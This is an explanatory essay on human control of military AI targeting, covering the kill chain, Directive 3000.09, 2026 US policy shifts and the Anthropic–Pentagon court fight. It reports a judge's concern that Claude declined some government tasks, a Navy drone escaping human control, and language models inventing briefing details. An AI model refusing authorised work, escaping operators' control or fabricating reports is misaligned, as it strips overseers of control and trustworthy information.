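# Human authority over military AI weapons and the pressure on commanders to trust automated assessments

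## Who decides in an attack, and where machines enter

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for possible targets, propose which to attack and, in some weapons, pick the target outright. Governments that field such systems say people remain in charge of the use of force. That claim is hard to judge in general because an attack involves many decisions by many people, and software now has some part in most of them.

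The best-known system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 experiment in searching drone footage. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Not all of them choose targets. *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026), a trade-press item about the Pentagon's AI chief, lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the system's newer uses. But targeting remains central. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*).

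### One attack, step by step

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. In deliberate targeting, planners have time to add a target to the schedule of air missions, and most planning cycles run for 72 to 96 hours. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the schedule, and the staff may have only minutes. A hypothetical example is a missile launcher that passes under a drone's camera on a farm track.

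The search for a target begins before the drone takes off. Commanders set priorities among targets, and their staff write a collection plan that sends drones and satellites to the likely places. Machines can now do the spotting. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), an explainer on Maven, describes how analysts in 2017 went through footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. Maven now scans satellite feeds for troop movements and targets, but anything it finds at this stage is only a candidate.

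Fixing the launcher means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. Staff in the air operations centre turn more sensors on it, and the air commander may have to decide whether to divert those sensors from other work. The staff need a positive identification, which is a judgement based on the object's visible, electronic or other physical characteristics. The US Air Force treats that judgement as crucial to having a valid target. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), also puts positive identification in this step for dynamic targets. Software does a good deal of the work in this step, and may already have combined a satellite picture, a radar return and an intercepted call into what the staff see on the screen as "launcher".

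*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis often determine why a force strikes one target and not another, so a machine that takes over those tasks displaces human judgement where it matters most. The argument fits the Air Force's own description of the process. An officer who is later asked to approve the strike can refuse it, but has little chance of redoing the identification in a few minutes and cannot consider objects that the software never flagged.

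If the launcher drives off, sensors have to keep it in view. After a gap, nobody can be sure that the vehicle on the screen is the same one, and the staff may have to fix or even find the launcher again. Computer-vision software can follow a moving object, but people still choose which sensors stay on the launcher and revise their estimate of how long it will remain exposed.

The approval comes in the step that the US Air Force calls "target". Staff check the launcher against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's directives on when it may fight). They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Then they need a yes from the approving officer, who holds the delegated authority to order this attack. Because there is so much to check, this can be the longest step, which makes it an obvious place to save time. In a Pentagon demonstration described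 by Newsmax, Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available forces and presented a commander with options. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a newer tool built from AI agents, programs that carry out chains of tasks with little prompting, and on continuing concern about how to govern them.

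According to Outlook India (2026), Israel's armed forces say that a human analyst identifies the target, an officer with the proper authority approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Kahn and colleagues describe Israel using two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Both accounts can be true if the analyst starts from a machine-generated list, but the official description then leaves open how much the analyst adds.

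After approval, the order goes to the weapon's operator, with one more confirmation that the target is hostile. The machine may do as little as steer a missile to a point that a person chose, but an autonomous weapon also selects the target. An armed drone with its own sensors may find and fix a target almost at once, and the US Air Force accepts that approval may then follow without lengthy coordination.

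Last, sensors scan what remains of the launcher, and people judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it. According to ExecutiveGov, Maven puts target identification, response options and outcome tracking in a single interface. This is convenient but risky, because a damage report that relies on the original identification without rechecking it will record a destroyed launcher even if the vehicle was a farmer's lorry.

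### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Most of the machine work in that story is decision support. A decision-support system produces automated assessments (identifications, scores, rankings, written summaries) or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees; developers now train them on large volumes of data instead. Some only process intelligence. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and, the company claims, alerts users when conditions they have defined occur. Other systems also produce target nominations, which are proposals to attack a particular person or object. The paper argues for discussing these systems separately, because an objection to one often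 does not apply to another.

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is essentially the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The weapon strikes when sensor readings, such as heat, shape or speed, match a general target profile. This doesn't require AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. Software that only navigates, or that locks on to a target a person has already designated, does not make a weapon autonomous.

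In practice, decision support and autonomous weapons differ in what the human approves. An officer using decision support approves an attack on a specific target, such as a missile launcher, at a specific place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon approves a type of target, an area and a period, and will probably not know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when. The ICRC (2016) described weapons already in service that could select and attack targets by themselves. Armed forces have mostly used them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under an operator's supervision.

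Diplomats have found it harder to define which weapons count as autonomous. States discuss these weapons through a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework of 1980. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a monitor's account of the 2025 talks, ranks "identify" among the most debated issues of the week. Each added function can narrow the category, because a government might argue that a weapon isn't covered if a person identifies the target. A United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session addresses a related loophole: a weapon is still covered if it picks its own objects from a class that people have set.

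### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers also sort weapon systems by the role a person plays in each engagement. With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage a target until a person approves. Most makers of loitering munitions, which wait in the air before they strike, say their products work this way. According to ICRC's *Loitering munitions* (2023), they typically mean that an operator monitors the weapon over a two-way datalink and must authorise the release of force. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene after activation, as with a buried mine.

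These labels are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India points out, and the degree of control depends on design, deployment and whether an operator can step in before the engagement. The ICRC counts some existing weapons as autonomous because they "have modes" that work autonomously, so changing a setting can change a weapon's category. Losing a datalink can have a similar effect. Wood and colleagues discuss "last mile targeting", in which software completes an attack after the weapon has lost its connection to the operator.

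Outlook India describes two drones used in the war in Ukraine. The first is an interceptor. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, its operator selects an incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor can then carry out the rest of the attack itself. The second is a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation found that operators directed it to the station and that its onboard software then selected the specific target, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from the wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it. If the finding is right, people chose the place and software chose what to hit there, which labels such as "human in the loop" don't describe very well.

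### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, regulates attacks whatever the label on the weapon. Three of its duties matter most here.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A target's status can change. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it serves that use, and a soldier who surrenders gains protection within seconds. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Striking the launcher beside a clinic therefore requires a separate judgment from striking it on an empty track, even if the identification is perfect both times. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify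 the target and limit civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. The attacker must keep checking after the officer approves the attack, and must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These rules bind states, armed groups and the people who act for them, but not machines. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that software may carry out technical tasks while people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for the result. It adds that the user of an autonomous weapon must be satisfied, when activating it, that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its period of operation, would be lawful. The ICRC is campaigning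 for a treaty, and it acknowledges that others take different views of when an "attack" begins. The need for human judgement is less contentious, and the CCW expert group affirmed it in 2019.

### Trusting the machine

A legal duty to exercise judgment achieves little if the person merely repeats what is on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, like a driver who follows the satnav down a road clearly signed as closed. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert came, like a driver who reverses into a low post because the parking sensor did not sound.

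Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a commuter whose satnav once led them into a jam might ignore its routes from then on, even though they are usually faster. In war, algorithm aversion can be deadly. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On Kahn and colleagues' reading, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

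Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right in the current conditions. For example, a walker with calibrated trust relies on tomorrow's weather forecast but gives less weight to the one for ten days ahead. Calibrating trust requires knowing the system's record in specific conditions as well as its average record, because software that recognises launchers well in open desert may do badly in a wooded suburb.

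### Four conditions for a human decision

According to the ICRC (2019), the supervisor of an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or a physical control. An officer who approves targets from a decision-support system needs much the same. Scholars and campaigners discuss this question as "meaningful human control", while the term in United States policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment". In practical terms, a person decides on an attack only if four conditions are met.

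The person deciding on an attack must have the authority to approve or stop it under the rules, and the technical means to do so, since an order to halt can't get through a jammed link. They must have information, beyond the automated assessment itself, that bears on whether the assessment is right. They must have time to use that information before the weapon strikes or the target disappears. They must also be free to refuse. An officer who has the authority, the imagery and ten minutes to decide may still approve a strike on a launcher because a general is waiting on the line and refusing would take more explaining than approving.

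## How command rules assign the power to approve and stop an attack

An officer who approves an air strike uses authority that belongs to someone higher in the chain of command. The political leadership decides whether and where a force may fight, the senior commander turns that decision into orders, and commanders at each level delegate part of their authority to the level below. They usually limit what they delegate. A colonel might be allowed to order attacks on vehicles but not buildings, or only inside one district. The general who delegated that authority remains accountable for how the colonel uses it and can take it back.

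Rules of engagement contain many of these limits. They are orders rather than law, and are often stricter than the law because a government may have other reasons for restraint, such as keeping an ally's support. Commanders can generally tighten the rules for their own troops but need permission to loosen them. The rules may also allow only a general or a minister to approve attacks on certain targets, such as dams. Self-defence is the usual exception, so troops under attack can normally fire back without asking anyone.

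Expected civilian harm is another common reason to send a decision to a higher rank. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it would kill or injure, based on the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. If the estimate exceeds what the approving officer may accept, the officer must refer the strike upwards or find another way to carry it out. This safeguard depends on correct identification, because staff count only the bystanders around a target they already believe to be military. If software has labelled a farmer's lorry as a missile launcher, staff don't count the farmer, and the decision may stay with the junior officer.

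Commanders also have legal advisers, whom Additional Protocol I requires states to make available. In a large headquarters, one may sit in the operations room. The adviser typically cannot veto an attack, but an objection carries weight because a commander who attacks against legal advice can hardly plead ignorance afterwards.

### One strike and the people who can refuse it

Suppose the missile launcher in the earlier example, which a drone is filming, stops sixty metres from a village clinic. The commanding general has authorised a colonel in the operations centre to order strikes on launchers, provided the staff expect no civilian deaths. Software has marked the vehicle as a launcher.

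An analyst has to confirm the target from the drone's picture. If the picture is too poor, the analyst can decline, and the colonel has no valid target. The colonel can send another drone or ask a second analyst, but should not overrule an expert on what the picture shows.

If the analyst confirms the launcher and the staff then estimate that the planned bomb would kill two people at the clinic, the colonel can no longer approve the strike. The colonel can still refuse it, wait for the launcher to drive on, or ask for a smaller weapon that brings the estimate to zero. If the colonel sends the request up, the legal adviser advises the general on whether two expected deaths would be excessive. They might not be if the launcher is about to fire on a city, but might well be if it has no missiles left. The general approves the strike on condition that the clinic's yard is empty.

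The drone's crew can still stop the attack. If children walk into the yard, the general's condition requires the crew to hold fire. The crew must also refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as one to bomb a clinic that has no military use. They have less power to refuse an order they merely doubt. A pilot who suspects that the analyst is wrong can say so and ask for another look, but may have to obey if the request is denied. Once the weapon is in the air, the crew can stop the attack only by steering the weapon away, which requires a working link and somewhere safe to send it.

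So only the general can order this strike, but several people can prevent or delay it. Fewer people can do so with an autonomous weapon. If the weapon finds the launcher beside the clinic by itself, no analyst, colonel or pilot looks at the yard. Much then depends on earlier decisions by the people who designed, tested and fielded the weapon, and by the commander who activated it. US policy on autonomy in weapons deals mainly with those decisions.

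### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials cite as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive governs weapons from design to use but leaves the approval of individual strikes to the chain of command and the rules of engagement.

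The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the ICRC's and covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets" by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A drone that hunts for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

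In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to its target, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The category also includes missiles that lock on only after launch, if tactics and procedures maximise the chance that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Whether a human selected the target of such a missile therefore depends partly on how crowded the area is.

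One of these definitions depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what its users intend. A drone whose software could choose among tanks by itself meets the first definition. But if the department intends to use it only against tanks that an operator has picked, the directive's flowchart exempts it from the senior review that autonomous weapons normally need. Field commanders may not later use the drone autonomously without specific approval, but this safeguard relies on them obeying a restriction that the hardware doesn't enforce.

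The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons became a subject of public argument in 2026. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, Tan (2026) sees a critical gap because there is no agreement on what the term "autonomous weapons" means. An update seems about right for the problem with the drone, since a few words on weapons that can act autonomously but are not meant to would deal with it.

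A larger omission is that the directive probably doesn't cover decision-support software. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. Software such as Maven proposes targets but fires nothing, so it probably falls under the last exclusion when it runs in a headquarters and not as part of a weapon. If so, the best-known US rule on human judgment in the use of force doesn't apply to the software that US commanders use most.

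### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive mainly requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Its glossary doesn't define this phrase. The word "appropriate" lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation, so a sailor who supervises a gun that fires at incoming missiles and an officer who approves each drone strike could both meet the standard.

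It is also mainly a standard for design. A weapon can allow its user to exercise judgment, but a user in a hurry may not do so. The directive requires users to act with "appropriate care" and to comply with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

The Department of Defense does not require a human in the loop for every engagement, and its directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people. For the more worrying ones, the directive requires three senior officials to give approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. An approved weapon must go through the process again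 if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode that is meant to be autonomous;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects;
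- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The table applies these rules to some simple hypothetical cases.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on one lorry an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun on a crewed ship that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
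| A similar gun that fires at people | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Device that jams hostile drones on its own | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |

Before a weapon enters service, reviewers must check its software and verify that its controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, that trained operators can readily understand the weapon, and that lawyers have completed a review. This legal review covers whether the weapon itself is lawful, so it can't replace the adviser's opinion on a particular strike, such as one beside a clinic.

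The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the law of war or the basic design standard. The review can therefore be waived during a war, when the pressure to field new weapons is greatest.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the review restrains anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review under the 2012 rules. Human Rights Watch recounts that when campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. If no weapon went through review, the Pentagon may have proposed none that needed it, or the exemptions may have covered those it did propose.

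### Testing, training and stopping

The directive requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for unexpected behaviour. After the weapon enters service, they collect data on it and test changes to its software. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but there is no numerical pass mark. Under the directive's glossary, "acceptable" doesn't mean the lowest possible risk. Unintended engagements include strikes on the wrong person and unacceptable harm around the right target.

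The military services must certify that operators are trained in what a weapon can do and how to exercise judgment over it. They must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in real conditions, including enemy interference.

The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, or else to break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But only an "operator-supervised" weapon must, by definition, let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon without live supervision can apparently pass the review if it reliably stops itself. However, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, require the ability to disengage or deactivate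 systems that show unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't explain how a commander would do that to a drone out of radio contact.

### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon has begun to plan for less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates the action, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

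These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they express an expectation and don't authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies don't autonomously select or strike targets. That may well describe current practice, but it goes further than Directive 3000.09 requires, so the department could change the practice without breaking the directive.

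The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. According to the memorandum, the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

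The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought that the order could mark a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The privacy group EPIC was blunter, titling its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum's wording allows either a light or a thorough revision of the directive. A system that a person only monitors and can correct would meet its definition of controllability, so the new directive could require less human involvement than the old one and still comply with the memorandum.

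Other decisions that autumn also favoured speed. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command. Two days earlier he had signed a memorandum to get counter-drone defences to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, and legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force. The rules for operational use did not change, but refusing a request now takes more work than granting it, and officials who review weapons respond to such incentives much as officers who approve strikes do.

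### Britain and China

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set on the weapon in advance. The British phrase is therefore about as flexible as the American one, and it doesn't clearly require a person to choose each target.

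Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026), which summarises the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. According to Semafor, other NATO countries are debating similar changes. The report on Britain is hard to interpret because such requirements may exist in internal orders that are stricter than the published policy, or the report may have simplified the policy.

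China has taken a narrower view of which autonomous weapons need regulating. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. An attack drone with a working off switch would fall outside that description, although it would count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The paper is a negotiating position, however, and doesn't specify which Chinese officer may approve a strike or what that officer must check first.

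### Anthropic and the limits in a contract

A supplier can also try to limit by contract what a commander does, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to do. According to the company's court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

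Anthropic says it set the second limit because AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon answered, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose and that private vendors should not dictate how. The disagreement mattered in practice because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, and Anthropic's clause would have kept Claude out of those weapons even after the department's most senior officials had approved them.

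After the negotiations failed, Trump ordered federal agencies in late February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, a label that Mondaq describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one statute. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Officials had justified the designation by claiming that the company kept a back door into its models after delivery, but later abandoned the claim. Lin also pointed out that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel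 Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. It is odd to compel a suspected saboteur to supply technology. Her order still left the Pentagon free to choose other companies. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that the department had planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September.

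On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who thought it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the statute to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

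The two courts' findings are easier to reconcile than their results, because a model can refuse a task even if nobody has a back door into it. Lin rejected the idea that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery. Katsas was worried about refusals that the company had trained into the model beforehand, and he wrote in his opinion that Claude had already declined some tasks from government users.

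The designation that the appeals court upheld remained in force in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

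Both judgments bear on who may stop an attack, though neither decides whether AI should choose targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, because a refusal trained into a model could halt an attack or a defence that every authorised officer wanted to continue. The company's engineers would not answer to anyone in uniform for the result. But a commander can learn of a written ban on one category of use before a battle and plan around it, and the Pentagon can buy other software for that task.

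The government has since turned its position into general policy. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or alter an AI system that US forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. The White House also directed agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Exceptions can last a year at most. If agencies carry this out, the remaining limits on autonomous weapons will be those the government sets for itself and those Congress or the courts impose.

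### Should the rules be looser?

Supporters of looser rules first argue that a crew facing a volley of missiles can't approve each shot, and that a navy that insisted on it would lose ships. This is convincing for missile defence, but the United States already exempts such weapons from senior review, provided that a person supervises them and that they fire at objects rather than people. The argument is weaker for attacks on ground targets. Some targets escape while staff deliberate, but the attacker usually has more time than a ship under fire, and mistakes are more likely to kill civilians.

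Jamming is a more recent argument, and a better one for attack weapons. In Ukraine, according to Semafor, AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct control. A rule requiring live approval for every attack would make such drones useless where jamming is heaviest. Often the operator can instead pick a specific vehicle while the link still works and let the drone complete the attack alone, which Directive 3000.09 already treats as semi-autonomous. This compromise fails if jamming begins before the operator can see any target, and the argument supports letting the drone choose only in that case.

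The third argument is that the enemy will not show the same restraint. One British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be true, and the side that waits for approval may lose engagements as a result. But how much human approval will weaken a force in battle is still a prediction, and the official offered no figures. The duty to spare civilians also still applies when the other side ignores it.

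Hehir makes the opposing case in an advocacy article, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026). She argues that the faster linked systems work, the less chance people have to notice and correct an error. She cites a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. She also says autonomous weapons can't tell a combatant from a child or recognise surrender. She presents this as a fixed limit but cites no tests, and it may not hold for every future system. Her argument doesn't depend on this limit, since she also expects more capable weapons to be dangerous in other ways, for example as tools for assassination.

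Some of the best support for caution comes from the military. The April targeting doctrine, as NDTV reports, acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. A senior US special operations officer quoted by Semafor said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it. It would make sense to write the guidelines before relaxing the approval rules.

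Requiring a person to approve an attack doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the case of the USS Vincennes suggests. Approval also adds little protection if the officer can't check the information on the screen. These are reasons not to treat human approval as sufficient, but they don't show that attacks would be safer without it.

Governments could also loosen the rules for one kind of weapon at a time. The exemptions in Directive 3000.09 already do this for supervised defensive weapons that fire at objects. The Pentagon could add, for example, drones that attack radars in unpopulated areas under heavy jamming, once tests show that they attack nothing else. A general move from approving attacks to monitoring them, which the new doctrine anticipates, would be much harder to justify. It would apply the reasoning behind missile defence to strikes in towns, where the machine's errors are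 harder to see and the people nearby are often civilians.

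## What a commander can check in an automated assessment

When a colonel has to decide about the launcher, the screen may show a box around a vehicle, a label, a percentage and a few lines of text. These come from sensors, databases, several pieces of software and many people. An error from any of these sources can look just like a correct result on the screen, so what the colonel can check depends mostly on how much of the underlying material the display includes.

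### From the sensor to the screen

A drone may film a vehicle from several kilometres away, through haze, with too few pixels for anyone to tell a launch tube from a load of pipes. A poor picture is the easiest fault to spot, provided the display shows the picture and not only the label. A wrong position is harder to spot. If the drone's navigation is off by 200 metres, the software may attach a clear picture of a launcher to a farmyard where there is no launcher, and the commander can find the error only by checking a map or another sensor.

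Software then compares the new picture with stored records, such as older imagery and lists of known military sites. For a building, the record may be the main evidence, because buildings stay in place and staff may see no need to find them again. But the occupants can leave, so an entry that was right when an analyst wrote it can be wrong five years later. The officer can tell only if the screen shows the entry's date. Even that date can mislead, because it may be when someone corrected the spelling of the site's name rather than when anyone last looked at the site.

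The officer can't see whether the pictures used to train a computer-vision model were labelled wrongly. The model learns from labels that people assign, so if they mistook fuel tankers for launchers, the model will too. Testers who use the same labels will count these mistakes as correct, so the test report won't show them.

A model can also fail because conditions differ from those in its training pictures, for example, if nearly all of them showed desert and the farm track is under snow. An image classifier gives the vehicle whichever known label fits best, unless its developers built in a "none of these" option. The colonel can see the snow but can't tell that the training pictures rarely showed any, unless the testers recorded where the software had worked and where nobody had tried it.

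Enemies look for weaknesses in assessment software. Armies have long put out dummy tanks and launchers to draw fire, and a dummy that fools a person will often fool a model. Researchers have also designed patterns that make image software misread an object that a person still sees correctly. A heat sensor may help, because a wooden launcher has no warm engine, but a careful enemy can put a heater inside. Ordinary test results are a poor guide to how the software will perform against an enemy who chooses the situations in which it does badly. Civilians can suffer as well, because once an army disguises its launchers as lorries, real lorries look more suspicious.

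The screen often combines the results of several models, as on MetaConstellation, the Palantir platform that Wood and colleagues describe. Suppose the camera software labels an object "launcher" and the radar software labels it "lorry". If the display shows only the winning label, the colonel never learns of the disagreement, which would have been a good reason to wait.

Companies also advertise large language models for writing briefings and draft reports. These models generate plausible text, but they can add a detail that no source contains, for example that the crew had begun loading a missile. Hehir warns that an officer could approve a strike within seconds based on a partly invented intelligence assessment, though she cites no case of this happening. The colonel can catch an invented detail if each sentence links to a picture or an intercepted message and someone opens the link. Omissions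 are harder to catch. If the analyst wrote "possibly a launcher" and the model shortened it to "a launcher", the colonel can find the missing word only in the analyst's original note.

Some platforms let the user ask questions about a recommendation. Wood and colleagues report that, according to Palantir, MetaConstellation users can do this in plain English. This may be a quick way to find the original note, but an answer drawn from the same data is not new evidence about the vehicle.

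### What a confidence score means

The percentage beside a label usually comes from the model itself. A typical image classifier calculates a number for each possible label, and a standard formula converts these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. The formula does not ensure that labels marked 90% will be right nine times in ten.

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right. Testers can check this by taking, say, 200 vehicles that the software rated 90% likely to be launchers and establishing what each one was. About 180 should be launchers. If only 140 are, the scores are too high, and the developers can adjust the software to show 70% in such cases. An officer looking at a single vehicle can't run this test, so someone must have done it beforehand.

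An adjustment to a model's confidence scores may fail when conditions change. Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods and found that the usual correction after training fell short once the data differed from what the model was trained on. War often produces such shifts, and when new vehicles appear, testers may need weeks to establish what they were.

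A calibrated score can still be useless. If one in a hundred vehicles in a district is a launcher, software that gives every vehicle a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a commander tell launchers from lorries.

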